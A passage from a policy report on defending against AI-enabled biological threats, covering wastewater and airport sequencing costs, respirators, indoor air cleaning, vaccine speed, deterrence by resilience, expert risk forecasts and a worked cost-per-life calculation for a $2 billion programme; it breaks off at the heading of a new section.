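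In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues calculated how much sequencing a site would need each week. They used sequencing data from earlier studies and compared the amount of each virus in the sewage with the number of local people infected at the time. The table gives their estimates of the yearly cost of one site. The ranges in the first two rows cover three American datasets, and the range in the third row covers two.

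| Virus and method | Noticing it once 1% of people have caught it | Noticing it once 0.01% have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like norovirus, sequencing everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, sequencing everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, after enrichment for listed viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

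Norovirus is cheap to detect in sewage because it infects the gut. Respiratory viruses are more likely to cause a pandemic and much harder to detect this way. The laboratories found no influenza in the samples where they sequenced everything, though few people had influenza when the samples were taken.

Detecting an outbreak at 0.01% instead of 1% means finding it when it is 100 times smaller. If cases double every 5 days, that is about 33 days earlier. In the dataset with the lowest costs, detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 that much earlier would cost an extra $1.8 million per site each year. A country could afford this at a few large sites but not in every town.

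Enrichment lowers the cost by capturing the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. The panel in these studies covered about 40 respiratory viruses. It would help detect a modified version of a listed virus if the probes still bound to it, but it could make a wholly unexpected virus harder to find. Enrichment is a sensible compromise for the threats that AI makes more likely at present, which resemble known pathogens. A smaller number of sites could continue to sequence everything.

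Field results show that the method can work, although they come mostly from the groups that run it. Lungfish (2026), a sequencing team that works with health departments, reports finding measles in the sewage of two states before anyone had reported a case there. SecureBio Detection (2026) reports that its network picked up a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, and made 21 later detections. The group acknowledges that nobody knows how many cases the network missed, so these successes don't give a detection rate. Measles is also a known virus that software recognises immediately.

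The network's speed is a weakness. Its fastest time from taking a sample to telling a health department was seven days, during which cases that double every five days would multiply by 2.6. SecureBio Detection thinks heavy investment could cut the time to three days, during which cases would multiply by 1.5. The group already uses frontier models for a first check of suspicious sequences, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80%.

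The largest recent trial took place during the 2026 World Cup. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) describe how their company, Biobot, spent ten weeks testing sewage from 14 American sites, which serve about 14 million people, for more than 3,000 viruses. They found 133 species that matter to human health but no Ebola, although a large Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rubella traces at one site stayed at a steady level, whereas an outbreak would have grown or faded. The sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain, and the area contained a facility that works with rubella antigens.

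The rubella finding may be the trial's most useful result for biosecurity. Though harmless, it suggests that sewage monitoring can reveal a virus that came from a laboratory. It also showed how much work follows an alarm. Biobot had no validated PCR test to confirm the source, and health departments wanted to know how sure they should be and what to tell the public. Matus and Harrison, who sell the monitoring, concluded that investment is now needed more for responding to warnings than for sequencing.

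### Travellers and airports

A new virus can cross the world in a day with an infected passenger, so airports are a good place to look. The American programme collects nasal swabs from volunteers and waste from aircraft. On 27 June 2025 it found BA.3.2, an unusual variant of SARS-CoV-2, in a traveller from the Netherlands. The first report of the variant in an American patient came more than six months later, on 5 January 2026. By February, the variant had been found in only five patients but in 132 sewage samples, according to *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* by Sabin, Smith and colleagues.

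That is a long lead over the clinics. However, scientists in South Africa had taken the first known sample in November 2024, and the American programme looked only for SARS-CoV-2, so it would have missed a new pathogen.

Sampling aircraft waste may make the broader search affordable. McLaren's team compared pooled waste from planes at Boston's airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant, and found that human viruses were typically about 13 times more common in the aircraft waste. If one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, the sequencing needed to detect it would cost about $75 for an aircraft sample and $1,000 for a sewage sample. The comparison uses four days of samples from one airport. Aircraft waste also comes from fewer people, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection.

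Sampling the air in airport terminals gives mixed results. O'Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, reports that 98.3% of air samples contained SARS-CoV-2. With nearly every sample positive, the detection rate could not show when infections were rising, and the level of virus in the samples did not track other measures of prevalence. Influenza was found in 17.2% of samples and closely tracked national clinical data.

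The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that a national detection system built around travellers would cost up to $100 million a year. The largest item is $44 million for swabs at 20 airports, which in simulations would find a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Another $10 million would extend aircraft waste sampling to six airports and find a virus before it had infected 0.04% of travellers, and $26 million would pay for sequencing samples from patients who had tested negative for familiar pathogens. Esvelt estimated that sequencing sewage at all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. Either system would cost far less than a pandemic, but the detection figures are still predictions.

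Early warning is most valuable for a disease that doctors would be slow to notice. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, modelled three ways of detecting a new virus in a deployed military population. Continuous environmental sampling was faster than wearable sensors or testing people with symptoms. Its advantage shrank when the disease spread very easily, developed quickly or made nearly everyone infected visibly ill, because sick people then reveal the outbreak. GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, which Esvelt co-wrote, distinguishes a fast and lethal "Wildfire" pandemic from a "Stealth" pandemic, in which a virus spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. Sequencing might gain only days of warning in a Wildfire pandemic but could gain years in a Stealth one.

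### Respirators

A respirator such as an N95 seals against the face and filters at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. It works against any airborne agent, so people can use it before anyone has identified the pathogen.

Real-world trials have found smaller effects than the filter tests suggest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mark Loeb and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear N95s or looser medical masks when caring for patients. In the N95 group, 9.3% caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5% in the medical-mask group, a difference that could easily be chance. Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted ordinary masks in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh. The share of people wearing one properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%.

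Both trials tested people's habits along with the masks. The health workers could catch COVID-19 at home, and most of the villagers still weren't wearing a mask. The results are a fair guide to what a government gets from recommending masks in a moderately dangerous pandemic. They are a much weaker guide to how well a good respirator protects someone who wears it all day because the disease kills a third of those who catch it.

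Esvelt would concentrate on giving essential workers very good protection. He argues that a society can survive even a very lethal virus if people keep delivering food, water, power, policing and health care, and he estimates that about 10% of Americans do this work. They would wear powered respirators, which pump filtered air into the mask. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and that a perfect powered respirator would let through between one and six. Since even one might be enough to infect the wearer, he would add germicidal light inside the device.

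In 2022 nobody made a respirator that was cheap, comfortable and reliable enough for this plan. Respirators for ten per cent of Americans, about 34 million people, would cost $1.7 billion at an assumed $50 each for a simple reusable design, or $17 billion at an assumed $500 each for a powered one. The lower figure is less than two years of the national stockpile's budget, and reusable masks last for years. Stockpiled respirators would help little, though, unless the workers could get them within days and trusted them enough to go to work.

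### Cleaner indoor air

Filters and germicidal lamps protect everyone in a room without requiring them to do anything, and they work even if the pathogen is unknown. A portable filter cleans air by drawing it through fine fibres. At a hospital in Cambridge, England, researchers found SARS-CoV-2 in the air of a COVID-19 ward on all five days of testing before they switched on filters, on none of the five days while the filters ran, and on four of five days after they switched them off. The researchers did not measure infections, so the result shows that filters can remove the virus from the air but not how many infections they prevent.

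Ultraviolet light kills microbes in the air, and hospitals have long used it near the ceiling, where it can't harm people's eyes or skin. The best biological evidence comes from a tuberculosis ward in Peru, where researchers piped air from the ward to guinea pigs. When the air was untreated, 35% of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward.

Far-UVC is light of a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can shine directly on an occupied room. Esvelt wrote that overhead lamps could remove more than 90% of pathogens within seconds and appeared harmless. In one test in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by 98%. A restaurant is a harder setting because people there catch diseases from someone a foot away. The lamps also produce some ozone, so ventilation is important. The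 case for installing them widely is promising but rests more on physics and laboratory tests than on data showing how many people avoided illness.

The cost of air filters grows with the number of rooms. As a rough illustration, 100,000 schools with 30 rooms each would need three million filters, or $900 million at an assumed $300 apiece, before electricity and replacements. Unlike an emergency vaccine, the filters would be useful immediately, because they would remove smoke and the viruses that cause colds and influenza. They must be installed before an outbreak, because nobody can refit a country's buildings in the first weeks of one.

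### Example 2: three partial measures

These measures can stop an outbreak together even if none of them could alone. Suppose each infected person infects 3 others. If respirators cut transmission by 40%, that number falls to 1.8. If cleaner air cuts the remaining transmission by 30%, it falls to 1.26, and the outbreak still grows. A further 25% cut, perhaps from testing people and isolating the infected, brings it to 0.95, and the outbreak shrinks.

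The percentages are invented. The example also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, that everyone mixes evenly and that nobody is immune at the start. In practice, measures overlap. A respirator adds less in a room with very clean air, for instance, and people who ignore one rule often ignore the others.

The first two cuts slow the spread greatly, even though only the last takes the figure below 1. After ten rounds of infection, 100 initial cases would lead to about 5.9 million new ones in the tenth round with no measures, and about 1,000 with the first two. Slower growth also leaves more time for a vaccine. If each round takes about 8 days, which fits the 5-day doubling in the first example, cases would multiply by about 18 in 100 days with the first two measures, compared with a million without them.

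### Vaccines and drugs

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, is the best evidence of how fast governments can move. Scientists designed a candidate vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published. Testing the vaccines and making enough of them took longer, so the government paid companies to build factories and produce doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Taxpayers lost the money spent on vaccines that failed, but doses of the successful ones were ready. Pfizer funded the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine itself, though it sold doses to the programme in advance. In that trial, 8 people in the vaccinated group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in a placebo group of the same size. Britain authorised the vaccine 326 days after the genome was published, and the United States followed nine days later.

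The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries have endorsed, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Designing a vaccine takes little time, so nearly all the time savings would have to come from trials, approval and manufacturing. The Belfer Center's report therefore recommends a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on, modelled on its arrangement for borrowing airliners in wartime. It also recommends that hospitals keep contracts for emergency trials ready.

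An existing drug can be ready even faster. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial took less than 100 days from enrolling its first patient to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Dexamethasone calms the body's reaction to infection instead of attacking the virus, so it didn't have to be designed for the new disease. Doctors still needed a trial to show that it would help, because steroids make some other infections worse.

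Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, wants a permanent Operation Warp Speed with a budget on the scale of national defence. The programme would keep factories running, run a timed exercise every year on an invented viral genome, and publish the results. As a co-founder of an mRNA industry group, he has an interest in such a programme. An annual test is still a good idea, because at present a government could fund rapid vaccines for a decade without finding out whether they could be produced quickly.

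Coller also thinks that 100 days may be too slow for a designed pathogen, whose first sign could be patients arriving at hospitals in several places. Esvelt made the same point with the Omicron variant, which infected a quarter of Americans and as many as half of Europeans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it in November 2021. A vaccine that met the 100-day target would have arrived after the main wave.

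Omicron spread in countries where most people already had some immunity, which prevented many deaths even when it didn't prevent infection. People would not have that immunity to a new pathogen. Meeting the 100-day target would therefore save many lives if other measures had slowed the pandemic, but far fewer if nobody had tried to contain it.

### Could an attacker outrun vaccines?

Besides speed, Esvelt's other objection to relying on vaccines is that pathogens could be designed to evade them. In a September 2026 post, which the blog Noahpinion quotes at length, he argues that vaccines will "reliably fail" against someone who can generate a thousand variants that escape immunity. Even a model whose designs worked only 0.1% of the time would produce an average of one success per thousand designs, with a 63% chance of at least one if the designs succeeded or failed independently. Esvelt adds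 that no such model exists yet, though some of his colleagues are trying to build them for good purposes.

The argument that an attacker could evade vaccines is strongest for vaccines made in advance. A stockpiled vaccine trains the immune system to recognise a particular target, and an attacker who knows the target can in principle look for a virus that lacks it. A vaccine designed after the release doesn't have this weakness, because its makers would base it on the variant that was spreading. Evasion would then matter mainly because a new vaccine takes time to make, or because several variants spreading at once would require several vaccines.

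Escaping immunity is also not enough to cause a disaster. Bushman, Kahn and colleagues simulated variants of SARS-CoV-2 in a partly vaccinated population. Variants that only partly escaped immunity either failed to spread widely or mostly caused reinfections and breakthrough infections. The danger was greater when a variant also spread more easily. A designer would have to give a virus several traits at once, which makes a 0.1% success rate harder to reach than it sounds. But the simulated population started with some protection, so the results offer little reassurance about a virus that is new to everyone.

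Defenders can use prediction too. Harvard Medical School describes EVE-Vax, a method that uses a virus's evolutionary history to design versions of its proteins that might appear in future. The immune responses to these designs largely matched those to real variants from five points in the COVID-19 pandemic. Vaccine makers could use the designs to test a vaccine against likely variants before those variants exist. However, the method depends on a rich record of the virus's evolution, and someone designing a virus need not follow the path that evolution would have taken.

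So vaccines could fail in the case Esvelt describes, but the evidence does not support "reliably". He still recommends vaccine factories around the world and research on drugs that work against whole families of viruses. He concludes that countries also need defences that prevent infection whatever the virus, such as respirators and clean air. That conclusion holds even if the chance of a virus completely evading vaccines is fairly small.

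In an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a virus researcher who designs biological products with AI put the emphasis instead on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, calling it the "cornerstone" of defence. The researcher accepts that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, including to evade drugs, but argues that AI can't invent a virus from nothing and that any design still needs a trained technician to carry it out. On this view, near-term threats from AI resemble natural pandemics and older kinds of weapon, much as the AI-designed bacteriophages resembled natural ones.

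This account describes the present better, because it fits the published experiments and Esvelt himself concedes that the models he fears do not yet exist. It is less useful for deciding on purchases that take ten years to yield benefits, because AI has repeatedly reached goals in other sciences sooner than specialists expected.

The two views support similar purchases for the next few years. Surveillance, protective equipment and fast vaccine production are ordinary pandemic defences that would also be useful against an altered virus. The views differ on how much to spend on protection against something that resembles no known virus. Someone persuaded by Esvelt would buy many more respirators and germicidal lamps and treat vaccines as a second line of defence, while someone persuaded by the War on the Rocks article would first make sure that countermeasures for familiar viral families exist,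 work and can reach people quickly.

### Deterrence by resilience

The Belfer Center at Harvard claims that all these measures might also prevent attacks. States traditionally deter an enemy by threatening punishment or by denying it the means to succeed. The centre's 2026 report argues that both methods are becoming less reliable for biological weapons because AI and cheaper biotechnology give more people dangerous abilities. Threats of punishment don't work when a government can't identify the attacker, and it can't restrict knowledge that thousands of people have.

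Its alternative, deterrence by resilience, is to convince attackers that an attack would not spread or would bring them no advantage. A country that detects an outbreak in days, traces its source, protects its workers and produces a treatment quickly makes a poor target, because the attacker would run the same risk of being caught for a much smaller effect. The report includes prevention and the tracing of attacks in the same system, so its proposal covers more than vaccines and sewage tests.

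Like RAND's argument for deterrence, the theory fits states best. The United States, for example, publicises its smallpox vaccine stockpile partly to deter attacks. The theory fits terrorists less well, and they are the main worry about AI. Esvelt divides possible attackers into powerful nations, rogue states, extremists and zealots. Extremists want to coerce others, so they may give up a weapon that would not frighten anybody. Zealots want mass death for its own sake, and he thinks nothing will deter them unless they believe every method within their reach would fail.

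No country is close to convincing potential attackers that a biological attack would fail. Even a good defence might only halve the deaths, and a cult that hoped to kill millions could regard half of that as success. Some attackers would also misjudge their chances, since people who join apocalyptic movements do not study public health spending carefully. A few might switch to bombs or chemicals, which would still do harm, though less than a pandemic.

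In the earlier hypothetical example, cutting the deaths per successful attack by 40% reduced expected deaths from 20,000 a year to 12,000. If better defences also persuaded a quarter of attackers not to try, expected deaths would fall to 9,000. If every attacker were a zealot whom defences could not deter, the figure would stay at 12,000. Most of the reduction in this example does not depend on deterrence, so resilience is a sound investment even if it deters no one.

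That order matters for how governments spend. A country that mainly wanted to deter attacks would announce impressive programmes, hold public exercises and say little about their faults, while one that mainly wanted to save lives would publish its failures and fix them. Coller's annual test with published results could serve both aims if the country did well, but the early results would probably be embarrassing.

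### Natural pandemics and agents that do not spread

All the measures in this section would help in a natural pandemic, but most would do much less against an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

| Measure | Does it depend on knowing the pathogen? | Use against a non-contagious agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCR tests of sewage | Yes | Little |
| Metagenomic sequencing of sewage and travellers | Partly, though a search for growing sequences does not | Little, because cases do not multiply |
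| Respirators | No, if the agent is airborne | Good, but only for people already wearing one |
| Air filters | No, if the agent is airborne | Some, in buildings where they are already running |
| Far-UVC light | No, though some microbes resist it better than others | Some, depending on the agent |
| Stockpiled vaccines and drugs | Yes | Often the main defence, if they match the agent |
| New vaccines | Yes, because designers need the genome | Too late for the first victims, but useful against repeated attacks |

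Cases of a contagious disease double, so finding them a few days earlier prevents many later infections. With anthrax, nearly everyone who will fall ill breathes in the spores around the time of the release. Quick detection still matters because antibiotics work best before symptoms appear, but it can save only people who have already been exposed. For an anthrax attack, an alert doctor or a sensor near the release is more useful than a weekly sewage sample.

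A budget designed only for pandemics would leave a gap that Project BioShield and the stockpile partly fill. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American health officials offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores. They could do so within days because the drugs already existed and were in storage.

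## Expert forecasts of the risk and of what spending would prevent

Whether vaccines, respirators and sewage tests are worth their cost depends partly on how likely an attack is. There is almost no historical data from which to calculate that likelihood, so researchers have asked people to estimate it.

### The 2025 survey

The best-known estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

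The respondents then considered 13 hypothetical AI abilities and gave a new forecast for each. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions. The median expert thought that if this happened by early 2026, the risk in 2028 would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

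Experts who thought the ability was years away had to imagine a world where AI had advanced much faster than they expected. Their 1.5% probably includes the danger from other abilities that they assumed would arrive at the same time, so it shouldn't be read as the experts' current estimate.

The institute also asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In this scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which raised the median expert's forecast to 1.25%. Respondents then assumed that developers had to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The forecast fell to 0.4%, so the experts expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

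The United States has not fully adopted either policy. Anyone can download capable open-weight models. In February 2026, Transformer reported that nobody in the country was required to screen DNA orders. The White House policy issued that November will not take full effect until October 2027, and even then it will apply only to buyers with federal life sciences funding.

The survey is also of limited use for judging budgets, because the institute reports no forecast of what vaccines, drug stockpiles, sewage monitoring, respirators or cleaner air would prevent, although most biosecurity money goes to such measures. Both measures in the survey's scenario are mainly rules for companies, so the results support regulating AI developers and DNA suppliers but do not show how much a larger health budget would reduce the risk.

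### A second round after the laboratory trial

In a later survey, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the randomised trial of novices in a laboratory. They also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but it doesn't represent a consensus, because the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

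This survey took place after o3 had matched the top virologists. If the earlier 1.5% estimate of the risk in that situation had been reliable, the new median should have moved towards it. It didn't, though the respondents and the wording were different.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing that the AI group had done no better than the internet group. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, since the trial tested only novices using models that were already becoming outdated.

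The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if the study were repeated with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group but only 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and 1.3% if half of the participants did. They expected lower success rates, with median forecasts for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

Forecasters have made errors in both directions. In the first survey they underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test, and in the second they overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. The virologists did worst, with a median forecast that 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. The true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck, but experience of the work didn't make people good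 at predicting how beginners would cope with it.

### Moulange's estimate and a model built from parts

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience gave a higher figure in his 80,000 Hours interview, putting the chance of an "AI-enabled" viral pandemic in 2026 at "something like 1% to 2%". The event he forecast is narrower than the institute's because AI must have contributed, though he didn't specify how much. It is also broader because he set no minimum number of deaths, so a mild pandemic would count.

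To support his estimate, Moulange said that the institute's experts had also arrived at around 1% to 2%. But the experts assumed for that figure that AI had reached particular abilities, and their baseline of 0.3% is well below his estimate.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models only the risk from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with various levels of education by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the police and other defences, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic would take off, and the number of deaths it would cause.

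Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus and the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.15%. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning an attack. In that scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold to 981,000, and the annual chance rises sevenfold to about 1%. The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

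Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, with a median of 0.6% and 8,000 expected deaths. The model's main advantage is that someone who disagrees with an assumption can change it in Righetti's online calculator and see how much difference it makes.

These estimates are similar, but their sources are not independent. Righetti co-authored the 2025 survey, the institute helped to run the survey of his reviewers, and Moulange cited the institute to support his own figure.

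### Why laboratory practitioners think attacks are rare

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and asked for reasons rather than probabilities. According to Olvera, they said biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons, regardless of the attacker's skill. An attacker can't aim a contagious virus or control when it spreads, and would have trouble vaccinating their own side in secret. A bomb, a gun or a cyberattack works better for almost any practical goal. AI also makes those attacks easier, so it may not make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

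This argument is convincing for attackers with political aims, but it does not apply to the people Esvelt calls zealots, who would want uncontrolled spread.

The practitioners also stressed tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of an instruction in a written protocol to move a liquid "gently". How gently depends on the molecule, the volume and the equipment, and a beginner who gets it wrong may never find out why the experiment failed. Aum Shinrikyo had perhaps $1 billion and a team of specialists, and Olvera blames gaps of this kind for the failure of its anthrax attack.

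A reader with laboratory experience commented on the essay that most such work needs only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry, and that the cult was freakishly incompetent. The laboratory trial partly supports both sides, because most of the novices without AI managed to grow cells but few completed the core sequence. Even the most sceptical people Olvera interviewed thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually replace much of this skill.

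Two of the interviewees also estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 university scientists and doctoral students and reduced this to 6,000 to 10,000 after allowing for skills, equipment and the ability to work out the method. Including the private sector might multiply that estimate by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, a biologist, began with 400,000 to 700,000 people and arrived at 40 to 70. He assumed that one in ten knows how to turn an assembled genome into a working virus, that one in ten laboratories has the right equipment and that one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough.

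Sharkey's lowest figure is 85 times Montague's highest. In a survey, their estimates would only have widened the spread around the median. The interviews showed that the gap came mainly from disagreement on two questions, how difficult it is to get a live virus from a genome and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. Such explanations are the main thing interviews add to surveys. The second question is about how laboratories are run, so researchers could study it without touching a pathogen, and a university that didn't like the answer could tighten its rules on working after hours.

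Interviews don't show how common a view is, because the interviewer chooses whom to ask and what to print. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, more than a dozen biosecurity experts disagreed about how much AI would affect their field. People's interests can also affect how they describe the risk. Olvera argues that advocacy groups have incentives to concentrate on the worst cases, but laboratory scientists have an incentive to play down the risk, since alarm can bring restrictions on their work.

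Some people who disagree about the threat agree on remedies. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of CSET thought that closing basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefense would achieve the most for the money.

### How far to trust the numbers

Olvera counts only one fatal biological attack by terrorists since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, so anyone who forecasts an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is estimating the frequency of something terrorists have never done. Governments may know more than most outside forecasters, who can't see classified records. Moulange notes that Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, told a Senate committee that those records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically.

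Forecasters also can't quickly check these estimates against experience. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. A decade without one would therefore do little to show which forecast is more accurate.

Selection could also bias the surveys. The institute recruited its 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks, a research consortium and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops probably worry about the subject more than other biologists do. The superforecasters' similar answers make this less of a concern, but the two groups haven't always agreed. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally predicted lower catastrophic biological risks than experts did. The exception was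 natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% and 0.85%. The groups may have been so close there because the historical evidence about natural pandemics is much better.

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That is about 2.5% a year over five years, eight times the institute's baseline. But the category isn't limited to biology, and $100 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

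Forecasts from a single panel also vary with the threshold for harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 5% for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, even if AI advances rapidly. The report gives no separate forecast for biological attacks.

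| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, including accidents, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial results |
| 80,000 Hours (Moulange) | AI-enabled viral pandemic of any severity | 2026 | 1–2% |
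| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group | Any one year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with strong AI help |
| Axios | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm of any kind | By 2030 | 12% |

Forecasts that depend on AI's abilities also go out of date quickly. Respondents to the 2025 survey considered thresholds that one model had passed before the institute published the results. Models have improved a great deal since, and none of the biological forecasts in the table accounts for the models of late 2026.

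Risk-modelling specialists at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were unsure whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one step of an attack. Their example was a cyberattack, for which there is far more data than for a biological attack. Some saw promise in using language models to simulate experts, which would make surveys cheaper and faster to repeat. But researchers would have to check the simulated answers against those of human experts, who disagree with each other.

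The forecasts are still worth using because a government that ignores them has to guess the risk anyway, usually without writing the guess down. It makes sense to use them to test whether a decision would change across the range of plausible estimates.

### Example: a $2 billion programme

Suppose a government is considering a biosecurity programme that costs $2 billion a year and would cut the annual chance of a major attack by a third. If the chance is 1.5%, the programme lowers it to 1.0%. If the chance is 0.3%, the programme lowers it to 0.2%. For an attack that would kill 10 million people, the calculation is:

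1.5% to 1.0%: 0.005 × 10,000,000 = 50,000 expected lives saved a year, at $40,000 each

0.3% to 0.2%: 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected lives saved a year, at $200,000 each

Whether either result is good value depends on what a government would pay to save a life. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. At that value, the programme breaks even if it saves about 240 expected lives a year. It would save far more than that in both cases, so a fivefold disagreement about the risk wouldn't change the decision.

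The assumed number of deaths matters more. This calculation uses 10 million, but the institute's surveys asked about epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, and most of those might kill far fewer than 10 million. The table repeats the calculation for Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths and for the surveys' minimum of 100,000.

| Deaths in the attack | Chance falls from 1.5% to 1.0% | Chance falls from 0.3% to 0.2% |
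| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 50,000 lives, $40,000 each | 10,000 lives, $200,000 each |
| 2.5 million | 12,500 lives, $160,000 each | 2,500 lives, $800,000 each |
| 100,000 | 500 lives, $4 million each | 100 lives, $20 million each |

Only the last case fails the $8.3 million test. The calculation leaves out illness and economic damage, which would make the programme look better.

The weakest assumption is that $2 billion would cut the risk by a third. None of these surveys produced a forecast of what a given sum would achieve. The closest figure is the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, but that forecast was for rules on AI developers and DNA suppliers. If the programme cut the risk by a thirtieth instead, each life saved would cost ten times as much. At the lower forecast, that would be $2 million per life for an attack with 10 million deaths, which still passes, and $8 million for one with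 2.5 million deaths, which only just passes.

Including natural pandemics lowers the programme's cost per life saved. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that would kill 10 million people, or an expected 200,000 deaths a year. If the programme's vaccines and surveillance prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save another 20,000 lives a year. At the lower forecast of an attack, the total saved would rise from 10,000 lives a year to 30,000, and the cost per life would fall from $200,000 to about $67,000. At the higher forecast, the total would rise from 50,000 to 70,000, and the cost per life would fall from $40,000 to about $29,000.

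Adding natural pandemics also makes the result less sensitive to the forecast of an attack. The two costs per life then differ by a factor of about 2.3 instead of five. If no attack ever happened, the programme would still save 20,000 lives a year at $100,000 each. The 2% and the tenth are invented, but a government can base such figures on a long record of natural outbreaks.

DNA screening and safeguards on AI models don't have this extra benefit, because they do nothing about a virus that spreads from an animal. Their value therefore depends much more on the forecasts of accidents and attacks. But they cost the public far less than $2 billion a year, so they need to prevent far fewer deaths to be worthwhile.

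## The dispute over biosecurity's place in AI policy

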